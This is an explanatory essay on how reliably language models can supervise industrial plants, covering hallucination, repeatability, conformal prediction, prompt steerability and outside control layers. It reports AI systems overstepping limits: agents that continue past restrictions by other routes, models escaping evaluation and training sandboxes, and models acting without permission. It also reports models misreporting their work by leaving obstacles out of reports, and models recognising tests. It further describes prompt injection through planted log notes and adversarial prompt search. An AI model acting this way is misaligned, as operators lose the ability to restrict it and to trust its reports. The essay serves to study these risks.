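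Access to documents reduces hallucinations, but less than one might expect. HalluHard, a test by Swiss and German researchers, uses three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. On the research questions, search reduced references to nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%. But even with search, in 29.5% of cases the source did not support what the model had written. A supervisor that reads plant documents could make the same mistake by citing the right manual for a limit that is not in it.

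Routine control work is closer to answering an easy question correctly every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures this.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A trained network is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, so the same input and parameters, with the operations in the same order, always produce the same probabilities. The inconsistency in the answers therefore has other causes, though people often wrongly attribute it to neural networks being inherently non-deterministic.

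| Source of variation | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A program draws each token at random | Always take the most probable token, or fix the random seed |
| Batching | The order of additions depends on how many requests the server processes together | Software that always adds in the same order, usually at some cost in speed |
| Wording | Inputs with the same meaning are different inputs to the network | No setting removes it |

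Batching can affect the model's output because computers round their results. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A server that processes many users' requests together may split up its sums differently when it is busy, which changes the probabilities very slightly. This usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. A plant that runs the model on its own computer can avoid the problem by keeping the hardware, software and batch size the same.

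Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with, and post-training can increase it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rephrasing a question accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers from Llama 2's chat version than from its base version. In a plant, the exact input almost never repeats, because the readings keep changing. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input could therefore still recommend one action at 71.2°C and the opposite at 71.3°C, even if nothing in the plant justified the switch.

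Repeatability is still useful because it lets engineers replay an accident and get the same output. But it does not make the output correct, and it can hide signs that the model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing. If the program had always taken the most probable token, it would have returned the same wrong date each time.

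### What conformal prediction guarantees

Engineers can also bound a model's errors without relying on its own confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists "distribution-free" methods among the ways to quantify uncertainty. The best-known is conformal prediction, which uses a record of past errors to calculate a range for the next outcome and works with any model.

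Suppose that a model predicts a tank's temperature, and an engineer records how far off it was in 99 cases. The engineer sorts the errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 2.1°C. The range for the next case is then the prediction plus or minus 2.1°C. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. In general, with $n$ past errors and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the engineer takes the error at position $k$ in the ranking:

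$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Pr(\text{the range contains the outcome})\ge1-\alpha$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The range is wide if the model is poor, but the guarantee still holds. When the model must choose between commands, the method returns a set that contains the right one with the chosen probability. A program can let the model act when the set has one member and call the fallback when it has several.

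Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million takes at least 999,999 recorded cases, so the method still needs the long test records that functional safety requires. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If the plant runs normally 90% of the time, the ranges could contain the outcome in 95% of normal cases but only 45% of abnormal ones and still meet a 90% guarantee.

The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, which means that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. Changed conditions break this assumption. Errors that the engineer recorded in summer with a new pump are of little use for predicting errors in winter with a worn one. An update to the language model makes the whole record out of date.

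Feedback makes an error range estimated from past data unreliable, even if nothing outside the plant changes. Each command affects the next measurement, so the errors are related to one another, and data recorded while operators ran the plant may not cover the states it reaches under the model's control. The range may also miss the true result more often for actions chosen by a planner, because planners favour actions whose results the model overestimates.

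An adaptive version of the method widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. This can keep the long-run miss rate near its target even when conditions change, but the range widens only after the plant has left it. Such a miss may be acceptable if it only raises a heating bill, but not if it means the plant exceeds a pressure limit.

Engineers can deal with feedback more directly by treating a whole run as one case. They let the model control the plant, or a good simulation of it, for many separate runs that start in the same way, and record the worst deviation in each. After 99 runs, the next has a 90% chance of staying within the 90th smallest of these deviations, regardless of how the errors within a run affect one another. The bound applies only to the system that produced the runs, so the engineers need a new set if they change the model, its prompt or the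 rule for calling the fallback.

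## Can the model be steered reliably?

Knowing when a model is likely to be wrong is of limited use if operators cannot change its behavior. Operators have weaker control over a language model than over a conventional controller. A conventional controller follows its setpoint because engineers built its feedback loop to do so, whereas a language model follows a prompt because training made the right response probable.

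### Setpoints and prompts

Suppose an operator wants to keep the water in the electrically heated tank 40 degrees above its surroundings. According to the tank's equation, this takes 5 kW. If the heater has lost a fifth of its strength, 5 kW keeps the water only 32 degrees above its surroundings. A controller that adds a little power every minute while the water is too cool will still reach 40 degrees, at 6.25 kW, without any information about the heater's fault.

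Typing "hold the water 40 degrees above its surroundings" into a language model only changes the probabilities of the next tokens. For a base model, the sentence is evidence about the document it is continuing. The next lines could be a log in which the operators maintained that difference, a report on why they failed, or more instructions. If operators carried out such instructions in 90% of the logs in the training data, an ideal predictor continuing a log assigns a 90% probability that they will do so again.

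Post-training makes the model far more likely to follow instructions, but this is still a learned tendency. The network's design doesn't guarantee that the model will correct a result that differs from the request. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) likens prompting to open-loop control, in which a controller sends commands without measuring their effect. A program can close the loop by measuring the result and reporting it to the model, but how the model responds also depends on its training.

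### Instructions and data share one channel

A conventional controller, such as a water heater's thermostat, stores its setpoint separately from its measurements. A faulty sensor can make it overheat the water, but no reading can change the setpoint.

A language model has one input, a sequence of tokens. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) formally describes the model as a system whose state is the whole sequence so far, where each new token comes either from outside or from the model itself. The operator's instructions, the sensor log, the technicians' notes and the model's own earlier answers all end up in this sequence. Developers mark which part came from whom and train models to give some parts priority over others, which is called the instruction hierarchy. But the markers are also tokens, so the model has to learn to respect them. *Position* (Li, Feng and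 Sun, 2026), a paper on the controllability of AI agents, reports that models often fail to prioritize higher-ranking instructions when lower-ranking ones conflict with them.

A technician might write in the log, "Low-level alarm on tank 3 is faulty, ignore it until Friday." A supervisor that reads this on Wednesday should probably take it into account, but it should disregard the note on Saturday and never apply it to tank 4. A line copied from a training exercise or an old procedure can also look like an order. Deliberately planting such a line is prompt injection, and Li and colleagues note that instructions hidden in outside data can control what an agent does next.

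Engineers could remove all free text from the input, but reading technicians' notes is one of the main reasons to use a language model. A compromise is to let one copy of the model read the notes, choose from a short list such as "alarm working", "alarm faulty" or "unclear", and pass only that choice to the supervisor. A misleading note could still cause a wrong choice, but any instructions in it would not reach the supervisor.

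A long log can also leave a short instruction with little influence on the output. In self-attention, the step in which a transformer passes information between tokens, the output at each position is a weighted average of contributions from the tokens available to it. If a 10-token instruction and a 990-token log get equal weight per token, the instruction gets 1% of the total weight. To get half, each of its tokens needs 99 times the weight of a log token. If the log is 9,990 tokens long, each needs 999 times the weight.

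Bhargava and colleagues prove that this extra weight has a limit, set by the size of the layer's parameters and of the token representations. Let $Y_{x,\perp}$ be the part of the log's contribution at some position that points away from the desired output. No instruction of $k$ tokens or fewer can produce that output if

$$\|Y_{x,\perp}\|>k\,\gamma$$

The factor $\gamma$ generally shrinks as the log gets longer. The theorem covers a single attention layer, so it does not prove that long logs stop instructions from working in a real model, whose many layers may restore the instruction's influence. But it gives engineers a reason to test a supervisor with logs as long as those it will receive in the plant.

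### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

In control theory, the reachable set contains every output that some sequence of inputs can produce from a given starting state:

$$\mathcal R(x_0,t)=\{\,y:\ \text{some inputs }u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\text{ give }y_t=y\,\}$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting state and $t$ is the number of steps. A system is controllable on a set of outputs if, after some number of steps, that set is reachable from every starting state. With a heater of up to 10 kW, the tank is controllable at temperatures between 0 and 80 degrees above its surroundings. It isn't controllable below that range, because no heater setting can cool the water below the temperature of its surroundings. Controllability means that suitable inputs exist, not that we know how to find them.

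*Taming AI Bots* (2023), an early attempt to apply the idea to language models, calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text almost certainly leads the model to it within a limited number of steps. Bhargava and colleagues dropped the restriction to meaningful text and measured how well short prompts can control the next token. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and used a search algorithm to look for up to 10 tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the most probable next token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all now long outdated.

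| Target token | Share of cases in which the search found a prompt |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next | Over 97% in all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model thought most likely | At least 85% in all three models |
| Any token in the vocabulary, chosen at random | 46% in Falcon-7b |

These shares are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work. In some cases, prompts of four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one. Among the random targets that the search could reach, the required prompt length was almost unrelated to how unlikely the target had been. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that an output can be reachable even if its initial probability is low.

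Operators want a model that can be steered to every useful output, but other text in the same input can then steer it to harmful ones. The search algorithm that worked best for finding prompts of four or more tokens was one that other researchers had developed to make chatbots produce objectionable content. People may also deliberately misuse robots and other machines that language models control, so access to a model's input needs as much protection as access to the machine's own controls.

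An engineer can calculate the tank's reachable temperatures from its equation, but a language model has no equation that simple. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a study from Apple, therefore estimate the reachable set by sampling. They divide the possible outputs into $N$ bins, send the model $m$ random requests and record which bins it reaches. If

$$m\ge\max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-p)}\right)$$

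then with confidence $1-\delta$, the sample includes every bin that at least a share $p$ of requests would reach. With ten bins, 95% confidence and $p=5\%$, this takes 104 requests. The method needs no knowledge of the model's internals, but rare outputs are expensive to find. To be equally sure of seeing every output that occurs once in a million requests, an engineer would need about 5.3 million of them.

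In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked models to write a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and a separate network scored the story's formality. After each attempt, a program gave the model the requested and measured scores and indicated whether the story was too formal or too informal. They counted a level of formality as controllable if the model could get within 0.1 of it from at least 90% of opening prompts.

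With no examples in the prompt, none of three small models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) could reach every level of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could. But the models often overshot the requested level, so a story that had been too informal came back too formal, even though the feedback stated both the requested score and the story's actual score. Larger versions of Qwen did better, but without examples even the 14-billion-parameter one missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for picking a formality at random.

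Results varied greatly between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing an even or odd number on request, or a string of a given length. FLUX-s, the best of the tested image generators at counting, was typically off by 3.5 when asked for 0 to 20 objects. None of the image generators could reliably put an object in a chosen part of the picture. Cheng and colleagues stress that a guarantee holds only for the requests, opening prompts and measurements used in the test. The leading models are much larger and probably follow such requests better, but they would need their own tests.

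Steering one property can also disturb another. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) asked models to rewrite texts with changes to properties such as reading difficulty and formality. Every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, also changed properties it should have left alone, and these side effects were severe. More detailed instructions and other prompting techniques helped only slightly. Control engineers call this coupling. In a distillation column, for example, a change that purifies the top product also affects the bottom one. Engineers handle coupling with a model of how each input affects each output, but nobody has such a model for prompts.

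Other methods act on the network's internal activity instead of its input. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* describes LiSeCo, a 2024 method that checks this activity as the model generates each token and moves it into a region associated with, for example, non-toxic text. LiSeCo resembles a safety filter inside the model and comes with a guarantee for simple properties. But the guarantee relies on a linear approximation of how the activity relates to the property, and whether a setpoint is safe for a particular plant is a much more complicated property than toxicity. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys such methods alongside prompting and direct edits to a model's parameters.

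### Does the model yield when told to stop?

Li and colleagues use "controllability" differently. They call a system controllable if authorised people can reliably stop, override, redirect or restrict it while it runs, and if it otherwise works as usual. They argue that alignment, by which they mean training a model to follow human preferences and rules, cannot provide this. Alignment changes what a model tends to do, but it doesn't ensure that people can intervene when that tendency is wrong.

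To support their argument, Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks for AI agents. Each task combines a goal with a restriction, and the agent fails if it keeps working towards the forbidden result. The tasks fall into six categories of computer security, such as gathering information about internal systems or keeping unauthorised access to a machine. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model plan and use tools, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The researchers also tested the agent with two added safeguards, a set of publicly available safety skills (SafeSkills) and an automated system for choosing skills (AutoSkills).

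| Tasks | Failures, agent alone | With SafeSkills | With AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Internal reconnaissance | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 75% | 71% | 72% |

The safeguards made little difference. The overall drops of four and five points would be close to what chance alone could produce if the runs were independent. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added a warning and then continued by another route. Li and colleagues say that agents often treated control signals as preferences in a conversation rather than binding orders.

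However, ControlBench puts the restriction in the same prompt as the task, so it tests whether an agent obeys one part of a text over another, which is the shared-channel problem again. It does not test a stop signal that works outside the prompt, such as a program that cuts off the agent's tools. Such a program would stop the agent in every run, whatever the model had learned.

The failure rates are also weak evidence of how often an agent would ignore an ordinary operator, because Li and colleagues generated the candidate tasks with techniques for getting around a model's training. Since the tasks involve things a well-trained model should refuse anyway, a failure may reflect poor refusal training rather than a tendency to resist the operator's control. Running each task with and without the restriction would help separate these explanations. As it stands, the benchmark does not show that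 controllability and alignment are separate properties.

The argument for external restrictions is stronger than the evidence for them, at least for control systems. An engineer who has to justify a claimed rate of dangerous failures cannot rely on a model's tendency to follow instructions, even a strong one. Li and colleagues propose a layer outside the model that holds the restrictions, checks every action against them and keeps a record. They call this a design target and have not built it, but industrial plants already have parts of it. An emergency stop cuts the power without going through the controller, and the monitor in a Simplex architecture can take over regardless of the language model's output.

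Li and colleagues argue that most existing guardrails judge one prompt or one action at a time, so an agent can accept a blocked step and look for another way to the same result. In the simulated chemical plant, GLM-5.2 did this kind of harm without any bad intent when it drained a vessel through a series of changes that a program had approved one by one. To prevent this, a restriction has to persist. If an operator forbids changes to reactor 2 until the next shift, a program can lock every valve that affects it, including the shared feed, and keep them locked whatever the model reads or writes.

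Outside equipment is less useful for redirecting the model. Stopping a model that supervises a plant helps if the plant is safe without it, but an operator who wants the model to save energy in a different way has to tell it in words. Locks and filters can limit what the model does in response, but they can't make it understand the instruction. Li and colleagues also concede that more control has drawbacks, such as blocked actions that would have been harmless and disputes about who may override the system.

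### Reward training as reweighting

Post-training is the main reason why models obey instructions at all. The formula for reward training with a KL penalty shows how much this can achieve. It weights each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If safe responses earn $\Delta$ more reward than unsafe ones, then

$$\frac{Q(\text{unsafe})}{Q(\text{safe})}=\frac{Q_0(\text{unsafe})}{Q_0(\text{safe})}\;e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

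Suppose a model would take an unsafe action 1% of the time before reward training, and the reward gap is $5\beta$. The odds of the unsafe action start at 1 to 99, or 0.0101. Training multiplies them by $e^{-5}=0.0067$, which gives 0.000068, so the probability falls to about 0.007%. For a supervisor that makes a decision every five minutes, that is about one unsafe action every seven weeks. No finite reward gap brings the probability to zero.

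Now suppose a misleading note in the context, or a long log from a plant where everyone ignored the rules, raises the original model's odds of the unsafe action 10,000-fold. The original model would then take that action 99% of the time. Reward training still divides the odds by the same factor of about 150, which leaves them at 0.68.

| Context | Unsafe actions before reward training | After reward training |
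|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 0.007% |
| One that raises the odds 10,000-fold | 99% | 40% |

A test in ordinary contexts would make the model look almost perfectly safe and would not reveal the 40%. The reward gap in the other context would have to be about $14\beta$ to lower the 40% to 0.007% as well.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the penalty refers to the original model throughout, and that the reward gap is the same in both contexts. Developers can widen the gap for misleading notes, and so improve the result, by training on such notes and penalizing unsafe actions more heavily there. But they can do this only for contexts they think of, or for ones similar enough that the training carries over. The gap can also be smaller in an unusual context, which makes the result worse than 40%.

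Defenders of post-training can reply that the formula describes an ideal procedure, while real post-training can change more than the probabilities of existing behaviours. Supervised fine-tuning teaches responses that the base model would almost never produce. Some developers use a weak penalty or none, and long reward training on difficult tasks may lead to new strategies. Training also cannot adjust a network's behaviour in each context separately, because the same parameters serve all contexts. Training it to ignore planted instructions in emails may therefore make it ignore them in maintenance logs too, which the formula does not predict.

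This reply is reasonable, and it means the 40% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. But changes that spread to untrained contexts can have unwanted effects there, and the further a model moves from its original distribution, the less that distribution helps predict its behavior. Neither version of the argument gives an engineer who needs a guarantee a bound on unsafe actions in untested contexts.

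### Staying within scope

Obedience in recent models can vary greatly between versions and between tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published for the launch of the company's flagship model in September 2026, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its users authorised. OpenAI based the test on a July incident in which its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

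If the test is sound, training can change this kind of behaviour a great deal in one generation. But a 0% rate in a test doesn't mean the behaviour can never occur. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a contrary result from an outside test of the same model. The UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain, all in simulation. Both results can be right, because a model may stay within its limits in one situation and exceed them in another.

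OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but dropped the plan after internal tests, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September. OpenAI confirmed the report. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it described its completed work to users.

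The same model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. But according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Jain said it remains hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

A failed connection and a deliberate access restriction can look alike to an agent, because both prevent it from finishing its task. Rewarding the agent for working around failed connections may therefore also teach it to work around access restrictions. An agent with general tools can look for another way to finish the task, whereas a conventional controller with a stuck valve can only send commands to the actuators that engineers have connected to it.

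OpenAI's decision is evidence that a developer's tests can catch a loss of control before release. It also shows that a more capable version can be harder to keep within limits than the one it replaces.

Stopping a model from outside takes time too. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access got through a gap in its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run ended about two and a half hours later. That delay may be acceptable in a data centre, but the tank's emergency drain in the earlier example had to start opening within seconds.

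OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after that incident. It had resumed by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company therefore relied on a physical or network limit in its own training runs, not just on better obedience.

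According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a related model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A model supervising a plant could therefore report that a procedure was finished without mentioning that a valve had failed to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test scores may not predict how it will behave in a plant during normal operation.
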